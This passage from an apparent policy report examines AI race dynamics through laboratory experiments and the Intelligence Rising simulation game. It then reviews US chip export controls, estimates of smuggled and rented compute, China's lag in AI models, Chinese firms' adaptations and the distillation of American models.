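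Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race.

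The researchers added the 10 percent risk level after seeing the first results, and players there chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This suggests people respond to risk when the difference is large enough, but the groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of participants at the 10 percent level and 23 percent at the 60 percent level. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite, the researchers found no significant difference between the levels.

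### What they found when they looked again

After both predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. For example, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after an opponent's Safe move would have about a 65 to 70 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

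The effect of being behind was less clear, because it depended on what both players had done in the previous round. The coefficients of the fullest model imply these changes:

| Player's last move | Opponent's last move | Change in odds of Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. A player who had just chosen Unsafe was more likely to choose it again when ahead. In a simpler model that left out how position combined with previous moves, leaders chose Unsafe slightly more often overall, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level.

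These findings are exploratory, because the researchers found them by searching the data after their planned tests had failed. If someone tests 20 unrelated patterns that are all due to chance, and accepts any with less than a 5 percent probability of arising that way, there is a 64 percent chance of accepting at least one. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests reduces this risk, and for 20 tests it gives a threshold of 0.25 percent. The opponent effect would meet that threshold, with probabilities of 0.1 to 0.2 percent in the two fullest models. The position effect would miss even the 2.5 percent threshold for two tests. Its probability was 4.8 percent in one model and 11.3 percent in a similar one that left out each player's first move.

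The opponent effect was also weak in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe. An opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of a player choosing Unsafe by only about a third, and the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A player's position is also hard to separate from that player's habits. Everyone started level, and only Unsafe moves could open a gap, so the player in front was always the one who had chosen Unsafe more often. A leader who keeps choosing Unsafe may be reacting to the lead or just prefer that option.

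The experiment's rules also limited setbacks to winners, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more in each round. This gave followers a stronger reason to gamble than they would have had if their own recklessness could hurt them, yet the experiment found only a fragile link between falling behind and taking risks.

Other contest experiments give more support to the idea that people gamble when they trail. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several in which people took more risk when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize, though the effect varied with the rules and with participants' earlier results. Poor odds can therefore lead people either to give up or to gamble. A follower that can only spend more on steady progress tends to quit once the gap is large, but the same gap gives it a reason to keep trying if a cheap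 gamble could put it in front. Players in the AI race experiment could not quit, so it cannot show whether they would have preferred quitting to gambling.

### Role-playing the AI race

Simulation games let players quit, gamble, negotiate or go to war. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game they helped to create, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The game progresses towards the development of AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

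In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from developing the technology first. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly to obtain compute, and its forces seized the island's chip factories. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it, and it made the players trust each other less. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the technology jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually cheated.

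No team delayed launching its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. Companies often told governments that safety was important, then left their own safety research until late in the game.

The players included university classes, student groups, trainees, think tanks and employees of AI companies, and most were not government officials. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. At least 39 of the games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so.

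The evidence is what three facilitators remember of 43 games, only 17 of which they had written reports on. They had also helped design the game, and they decided the results of the players' actions. The finding that a chip shortage slows AI without stopping it therefore partly reflects their own views. The refusals to delay are better evidence, because the players made those decisions themselves. Even so, players have little reason to wait when the game is about to end, and no real people die if a launch goes wrong.

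The facilitators became more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They also concluded that good outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such an agreement would give the losing side an acceptable way out, which the American terms of 1941 did not give Japan.

### What small stakes can say about governments

Participants in the AI race experiment could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. Stakes this low probably make people too willing to keep competing. Someone who overspends by 72 percent in a laboratory loses a little money, but a state that planned to spend 10 percent of its output on defence and overspent by as much would be spending about 17 percent. Governments also employ analysts who can work out when a contest is lost, as Germany seems to have done in the battleship race before 1914.

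Other differences give governments more reason to keep going than participants had. A participant who loses to an anonymous stranger only misses out on a prize, but a government may expect the winner to use its advantage against it, and its leaders may fear losing power if they give up. Participants could also see the score, while a government has to guess how far behind it is. Nobody knows whether these differences outweigh the effect of the larger bill.

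The experiments help test the assumption that followers quit as soon as they should, but they are of little use for estimating how large a lead would make China quit. If people who have read the rules and can see the score keep paying to chase a leader they will almost certainly not catch, a government with worse information and an arms industry to satisfy may well do the same.

None of these experiments tested the central feature of chip controls: the leader deliberately slows the follower. In the patent races the experimenters assigned the head starts, and in the AI race players fell behind because they had chosen Safe more often. An experimenter could let some leaders pay to slow their opponents and have a computer slow other players at random by the same amount. If players slowed by an opponent competed harder or took more risks than players slowed by the computer, the difference would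 measure how much they were reacting to who caused the gap rather than to its size.

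## How much chip controls have slowed and taxed Chinese AI

The chip controls are an example of a leader paying to slow its follower, and after four years researchers can measure some of the results. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and its companies pay more for compute than American companies do, yet its best models are only months behind the best American ones. The extra cost is heavy for those companies but tiny relative to China's economy.

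### Four years of rules

The first Trump administration cut Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, off from TSMC's factories. It also kept the Dutch firm ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, described both steps in testimony to a House committee in April.

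Earlier measures singled out one company and one type of machine. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted whole categories of goods: advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, altered its best products to stay within the limits. By CSIS's count, Chinese companies bought about 790,000 of the altered chips before the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits in October 2023.

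The rules now rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, is about a seventh as fast.

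The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) extended the controls on chipmaking tools and on goods made abroad. The US government can control a foreign product if American technology went into making it, so a Taiwanese factory may need American permission to make a chip for a Chinese designer. The rule also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors.

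Policy on finished chips then changed direction repeatedly. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 to China, which halted sales, and in July it let them resume. About two weeks later, according to Fortune (2025), China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track the H20 or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor. China then restricted H20 imports.

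In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Its conditions include a cap on sales to China and Macau at half the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

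Most Chinese companies could still legally rent Nvidia chips that they could not buy, using them over the internet in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, the Singapore company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

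The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, added up across data centres that operate as one system. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s, less than a hundredth of the about 100,000 chips in the largest American training clusters when CSIS assessed them.

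The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Data centres can also keep serving Chinese shopping and social media companies that use the chips to recommend products and posts. The same chips can train a language model, so this exemption depends on operators knowing what their customers run.

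The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department normally drafts its own rules. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, saw this as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, so estimates of Chinese compute do not yet show the rule's effect.

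### Chinese chips against foreign ones

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. Most of the Nvidia chips were slower versions made to comply with the controls.

Chinese chips have since gained a large share of their home market, reaching 41 percent in 2025, according to figures from the market researcher IDC that Chan cites. Huawei accounted for about half of that. Nvidia had held 90 percent or more of the market before 2023. But market share is a poor guide to output, because legal imports fell when H20 sales stopped. The Chinese share would have risen even if Chinese factories had made no more chips than before.

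China looks much weaker when measured by computing power. A September 2026 estimate summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's production of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, calculated that the January rule could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power that China could make for itself in 2026.

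The controls directly cause much of the shortfall. Chinese chip factories cannot buy EUV machines, so they print fine patterns by exposing each layer several times on older equipment. As Chan explained, this spoils more chips and raises the cost of the good ones. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted that Huawei's next bottleneck would be high-bandwidth memory, another controlled product.

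China is much better at using foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. In 2022 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, reached an advanced generation of chips on machines that experts had thought inadequate, while Soviet industry made poor use of even the complete Japanese factory at Yerevan. Denying China equipment therefore probably accounts for more of its lag than the Western embargo did for the Soviet Union's.

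### Smuggled and rented chips

Official sales figures leave out much of China's compute. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China, including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. Estimating how many chips get through is harder.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most fully explained estimate. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same 8-bit speed. Its researchers made two separate estimates of smuggling through the end of 2025 and then blended them:

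- For diversion, they added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted doubtful allegations, then scaled the total up for cases nobody had caught. The median result was 530,000.
- For resale, they multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the chips each one handled, then allowed for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median was 700,000.

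The combined estimate was 660,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and about 3 percent of the world's. The range is wide mainly because the researchers had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. They considered detection rates from 10 to 80 percent, which give totals that differ by a factor of eight for the same number of caught chips.

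A larger figure spread quickly in November 2026. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, a SemiAnalysis article of 12 November, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Their source is SemiAnalysis's Accelerator Model, a commercial database that tracks AI chips from production to destination, so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

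Gigawatts measure electricity, so the computing speed that 1.5 gigawatts can support depends on the chips. If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.15 million of them. A chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation draws about 1.8 kilowatts and is about two and a half times as fast, so 1.5 gigawatts of those would equal about 2.1 million H100s. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is therefore roughly two to three times Epoch AI's median, but it also covers most of another year.

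*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) supports the figure with trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may export, but the average price of servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests AI hardware. *No Red Flags* estimates the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

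That trade would account for only roughly a quarter of the claimed total. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys about 27,500 servers, which would need about 0.4 gigawatts if each holds eight Blackwell chips and draws 14 kilowatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years and less visible routes. Nanos and his co-authors think the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

Epoch AI found a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

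Rented compute is even harder to count, because the chips never cross the border. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every source of supply, including chips rented abroad, and reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague separately estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs and also arrived at 2.8 million. The second author concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

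These estimates seem to disagree about China's share of the world's compute because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, by customs records, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% (United States: 72%) |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Smuggled chips only, to the end of 2025 | About 3% |
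| ChinaTalk | Everything Chinese companies can use, including smuggled and rented chips | About an eighth |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a still lower figure for ownership, with Chinese companies holding just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. Their share had been falling. CSIS's projection for the same date looks much more favorable to China, with 4.6 million AI chips against 14.3 million in the United States, but it counts a slow H20 the same as a Blackwell.

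If smuggled chips were a third of the compute inside China, the country held about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Subtracting that from ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million leaves about 0.8 million rented abroad. Smuggled and rented chips together would then make up about half of what Chinese companies use, close to Grunewald's estimate. Until this November, China had roughly twice as much compute under the controls as it could get by buying legally and making its own.

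### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how long a Chinese model takes to match a test score that an American model reached first. Chan put the gap in April 2026 at "several months or more". Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests into one score, had earlier found an average lag of about seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

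Chinese AI lags by much less than the difference in compute would suggest. If the compute behind leading models tripled every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach each level of compute about two years late. Chan attributes the smaller lag to more efficient models, smuggling, rented compute and distillation. CSIS's analysis adds that national compute totals can mislead, because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips in one place.

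That last argument now looks weaker. Harithas, who made it, expected China to assemble clusters as large as the biggest American ones for some years. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Chinese laboratory that rents Nvidia chips in several countries might still have more computing capacity than Horinger, but the new rule targets such rentals.

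Test scores also don't measure all of the harm. A developer with few chips can train one strong model and then struggle to serve it to millions of customers or run many experiments for the next one. An American company may keep its best model private, in which case comparing released models understates its lead.

### Short of chips or short of money

Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories are short of both compute and capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even if Alibaba could buy any chip it liked, its budget would be less than a quarter of Microsoft's.

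Chip controls have raised the price Chinese companies pay for computing power. In several of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, H100s cost about $25,000 each before the smuggler's markup. Chinese companies paid almost $18 billion for legal H20s with the combined speed of only about 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, more than three times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the penalty, because the H20 has good memory and runs models better than its raw speed suggests.

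If Alibaba were limited to H20s, Microsoft could buy about 15 times as much compute, because it has 4.5 times the money and pays less than a third as much per unit of speed. Smuggling reduces the price penalty, since smuggled chips sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and renting abroad may reduce it further. For a Chinese company with good access to smuggled chips or compute rented abroad, lack of money probably matters more than the controls.

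But the controls are partly responsible for the shortage of money. Investors have less reason to finance a data centre that cannot get good chips, and a laboratory without chips has less to sell. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has separated the effects of weak models, lower prices and Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software on that difference.

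The Institute for Progress tried to isolate the effect of the controls by comparing policies. It estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would shrink that advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending mainly on how many chips China bought. The 1.2 estimate would require Chinese companies to buy chips on nearly the American scale, which is hard to believe given Chan's figures. Even if the advantage shrank only to 6.7 times, the controls would be responsible for most of the gap.

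Beijing is now responsible for some of the shortage too. Crawford (2026), citing Reuters, wrote in *Where Are the Chips Now?* in late November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. The stored chips have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025. Crediting the whole shortfall in China's compute today to American pressure therefore overstates the effect of that pressure.

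### Do the controls work?

In a Hudson Institute publication arguing for tighter controls, David Feith writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also says that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described their limited access to compute. Their statements are useful evidence, though companies that want the rules relaxed have a motive to complain. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI.

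The historian Chris Miller's book *Chip War* gives a reason to expect the advantage to last. It shows how a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea came to control steps in chipmaking that no country can easily repeat alone. Harithas argues for patience on the grounds that the leading models will eventually need more chips than China can gather.

The best case against the controls starts from the premise that they have had an effect. Chan judged that they had slowed China's AI in the near term but were unlikely to halt it, and that they might speed up its chip industry in the long run. He would keep the controls but make them selective. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, emphasises the cost to American chipmakers, which lose Chinese sales that would have paid for research while Huawei gains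 customers.

ITIF's point about research is weaker while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell most of what it makes to other buyers. The January rule requires exporters to show that chips for China will not use up factory capacity that American customers need. Huawei's gain in customers is harder to dismiss, because software written for its chips makes those customers more likely to stay.

Patel and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis defended renting in particular, arguing that when Chinese laboratories use chips in foreign data centres, American companies earn the profits and Washington can monitor the work and cut off access almost instantly. This is a good argument if Washington does monitor the work and is willing to cut off access. The threat of a cutoff also gives the United States leverage in negotiations, which chips already exported to China do not. But a laboratory that has finished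 training a model keeps it after the rental ends.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will have its effects. People who expect the next two or three years of AI to settle the contest will accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035 in exchange for a weaker Chinese AI industry now. That will seem a bad exchange to anyone who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as Chan says Chinese policymakers do.

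### AI spending beside the Soviet defence burden

A simple way to test the hope that controls will exhaust China is to compare the spending of large American technology companies with the output of the two economies. Chan put the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. By October the plans totaled as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Some of that money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some is spent abroad. Annual output is roughly $32 trillion in the United States and $20 trillion in China.

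| | Yearly spending | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Four American companies, 2026 | $740 billion | 2.3% |
| Alibaba, average of its three-year plan | $18 billion | 0.1% |
| China, if all its AI investment came to $100 billion | $100 billion | 0.5% |
| Soviet defence, early 1980s | – | About 15% |

The third row is an assumed total, more than five times Alibaba's yearly rate, and the true total could be higher. But China would have to spend about $460 billion to match the four American companies' spending as a share of national output, and about $3 trillion to match the Soviet burden. AI spending is nowhere near exhausting China. The comparison also makes the exhaustion argument look stronger than it is, because data centres, unlike missiles, can earn money.

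The gap is larger if we count only the costs that the controls add. Chinese buyers paid about $12 billion more for all those H20s than the same speed would have cost at the normal H100 price. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. These were worth perhaps $10 billion at manufacturers' prices, so a markup of 50 to 100 percent cost another $5 billion to $10 billion. The total is about $20 billion, or 0.1 percent of China's yearly output. It leaves out state spending on chip factories and any growth China loses by having less AI. Even if those made the cost ten times larger, it would be about a fifteenth of what the Soviet Union spent on defence as a share of output.

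American companies bear costs too. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), though not all of it would have gone to American firms. Losing that business for good would cost about 0.04 percent of American output. Losing a year of H20 sales, with no other buyer for the chips, would cost about 0.06 percent. As a way of imposing costs, the controls therefore roughly break even or do a little better. Their main effect is to deny China chips, and the sums involved are far too small to change how either government plans its budget.

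The United States spends more on AI than China does, both in dollars and as a share of output, and the spending is straining its companies' finances. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes Oracle's commitments, and some of the leases run for up to 30 years.

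The United States is not necessarily closer to exhaustion than China. Shareholders and lenders fund most of the American spending because they expect a return, and the companies were very profitable before the spending began. But investors can withdraw much faster than a defence ministry. If AI revenue disappoints, American companies could cut their building plans within a year or two, and the lead the controls are meant to protect would shrink without China doing anything.

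## How Chinese firms and the Chinese government have responded

A cost of around 0.1 percent of economic output gives China's leaders little reason to leave the AI contest, and they have shown no sign of wanting to. Chinese companies have mostly adapted to the controls by finding other suppliers, getting more out of weaker chips and training on the output of American models. The government has bargained over minerals but hardened its position on chips, and has kept out some that Washington was willing to let companies sell. China was trying to become self-reliant before the controls began, so it is hard to tell how much of this they caused.

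### Who lost suppliers and who found new ones

The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, used it and two smaller lists to measure how the restrictions affected companies on both sides. They collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations on the lists by hand and matched them to a commercial database of suppliers and customers. They then compared American firms that supplied these organisations with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customer on the lists. They followed both groups for three years before and after a listing.

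Losing a listed customer hurt American suppliers. In the 20 days after a listing was announced, their shares fell 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. Their revenue then fell 8.6 percent and their employment 6.6 percent relative to the comparison group. They did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

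American suppliers also withdrew from China more widely than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and they started 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones with Chinese firms. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, suggests that suppliers had become aware of the risk of further controls, or feared that an unlisted customer would pass the goods to a listed one. Unlisted Chinese companies therefore had a reason to look for Chinese suppliers too.

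Chinese companies listed under US export controls recovered better than their American suppliers. They lost more American suppliers and gained more Chinese ones than unlisted Chinese firms did, and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. Firms outside the United States that already sold to the listed companies gained revenue, most clearly in countries allied with the US. ASML, for example, sold more lithography machines to listed Chinese firms for several years before the Dutch government restricted those sales.

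The evidence of American suppliers' losses is strong, because their share prices had not been falling abnormally before the announcements and dropped within days of them. The revenue and employment figures are a little weaker as evidence. When Washington listed the same customer several times, Crosignani and colleagues kept a case only if the supplier's shares fell most at the first listing. This rule dropped 17 of the 156 cases and makes harm easier to find, although the full sample gave similar but noisier results.

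The evidence on Chinese substitution has limits. Washington tends to put prominent companies such as Huawei on its restriction lists, and the Chinese state might have pushed these companies towards Chinese suppliers anyway. Listed and unlisted firms were on similar paths beforehand, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them. The database also counts suppliers without measuring their quality, so a company that replaces an American chip with a Chinese one half as fast has the same number of suppliers but a worse product. The data end in September 2023, so they are much better evidence on the effects of listing companies than on the effects of the October 2022 chip rules.

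### What the patents show

American companies may also have brought fewer inventions to China. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, counted monthly patent applications from 2015 to 2020 in 39,076 narrow fields of technology. In the fields they considered restricted, American filings in China fell by about 11 to 33 percent compared with other fields. The paper's figures of 12 to 40 percent are coefficients from logarithmic models, where −0.40 means a fall of about 33 percent. Filings by other foreigners in the same fields barely changed, and Chinese filings rose by 0.5 to 3.5 percent.

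An algorithm sorted the fields by how American filings changed after January 2018, when the first tariffs of the trade war began. The researchers labelled the group with the steepest fall, which contained 12 percent of all fields, as restricted, although Washington had not restricted anything in particular in those fields. Choosing the group this way ensured that it would show the largest fall. The researchers found no comparable fall in 1,000 random sets of fields, but those sets had not been chosen for falling. American filings rose by more than half in another of the algorithm's groups and fell by only 5 percent across all fields.

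The study is therefore weak evidence that policy caused the decline. Its data end two years before the chip controls, so it provides no evidence about them. Not patenting an invention in China also does not keep it secret there, because if the company patents it in the United States, engineers in China can read the American patent.

Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, measured where the science behind Chinese inventions comes from. They translated the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese patents, picked out the scientific phrases and searched for them in earlier research papers. In 2000, papers from China accounted for 1 percent of the matches and American papers for 32 percent. By 2025 the shares were 26 percent and 17 percent, and China had been ahead since 2021. American papers still had a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology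 and high-performance computing.

They also traced each phrase to the country where it first appeared. Among phrases less than ten years old when a patent used them, the share from China rose from 7 percent in 2000 to 46 percent in 2025. Among older phrases, the share was 41 percent from the United States and 3 percent from China, but Washington cannot withhold ideas published decades ago.

The study has no comparison group, so the trend cannot show what effect the chip controls had. China took the lead a year before the controls began in October 2022. The database of papers also ends in January 2024, so it leaves out nearly all the science that Chinese researchers could have done in response. The study does show that reliance on American science had been falling for two decades when the controls began. Chen and Esposito conclude that Washington is losing the leverage it hopes to use. That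 is a good argument against limiting scientific exchange, but it matters less for chips, because China's chipmakers are shorter of machines and manufacturing experience than of published science.

### Open models and weaker chips

Chinese AI companies often release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the models. Alibaba released more than 100 such models in 2024. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue that American pressure makes open models more attractive in China, because no foreign government can cut off a model that a company already runs on its own computers.

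To test this, they counted how often developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, made their own copies of projects related to language models in the five weeks before and after four American policy dates: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Copying by developers they assigned to China rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for the United States.

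The result depends on a rough guess about where developers live. Jin and colleagues assigned all activity up to hour 17 to China and all later activity to the United States. If those hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the "Chinese" hours also include the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York.

The timing of the events also makes the results harder to interpret. The study measured each change from the week before the event, and for the October 2022 controls that week was China's National Day holiday, when developers were presumably less active. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 controls, within the study's five-week window. The study also compared language-model projects with other software, which helps account for the holiday but not for the new model. The increase may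 be real, but the study is only weak evidence that American policy caused it.

Jin and colleagues also found that the number of Chinese papers on making AI cheaper to train and run rose after 2022 relative to the number of American ones. They compared numbers of papers, so some of the increase may come from the general growth of Chinese AI research.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives more direct evidence that scarce chips encouraged efficiency. It examined the code that the internet company Tencent published with its Hunyuan-Large model in November 2024. Tencent had trained the model on H20s, Nvidia's slower chips for China. The company used a design that divides a model into specialised parts and runs only some of them for each word, stored numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, and spread the model across many chips in a way that reduced waiting. The H20 helped because it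 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the usual H100.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that hardware-based controls are futile. But American laboratories use the same methods on better chips, so the methods alone do not close the gap. Tencent's success also depended on an American chip that Washington still allowed it to buy.

### Learning from American models

A company with few chips can also save compute through distillation, which trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original form, the weaker model learns to match the probabilities that the stronger one gives to each possible next word. A company that can only access a rival's model over the internet usually cannot see all of these probabilities, but it can send the model a very large number of questions and train on the answers and worked steps.

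Distillation saves compute by letting a follower skip failed attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory's model tries a hard problem 100 times before it finds a solution worth learning from. The laboratory has to run all 100 attempts, while a follower that asks the model for the solution needs only one. The follower still needs its own chips to train its model and serve customers, so distillation only partly makes up for a shortage of compute.

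On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). The six included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026).

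Chinese officials are right that distillation is a standard technique. American laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and no law forbids it as such. The Americans object to its use on a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit in their terms of service. A company that pays for a model's answers and uses them this way breaches its contract, but whether it has also stolen anything is a harder legal question.

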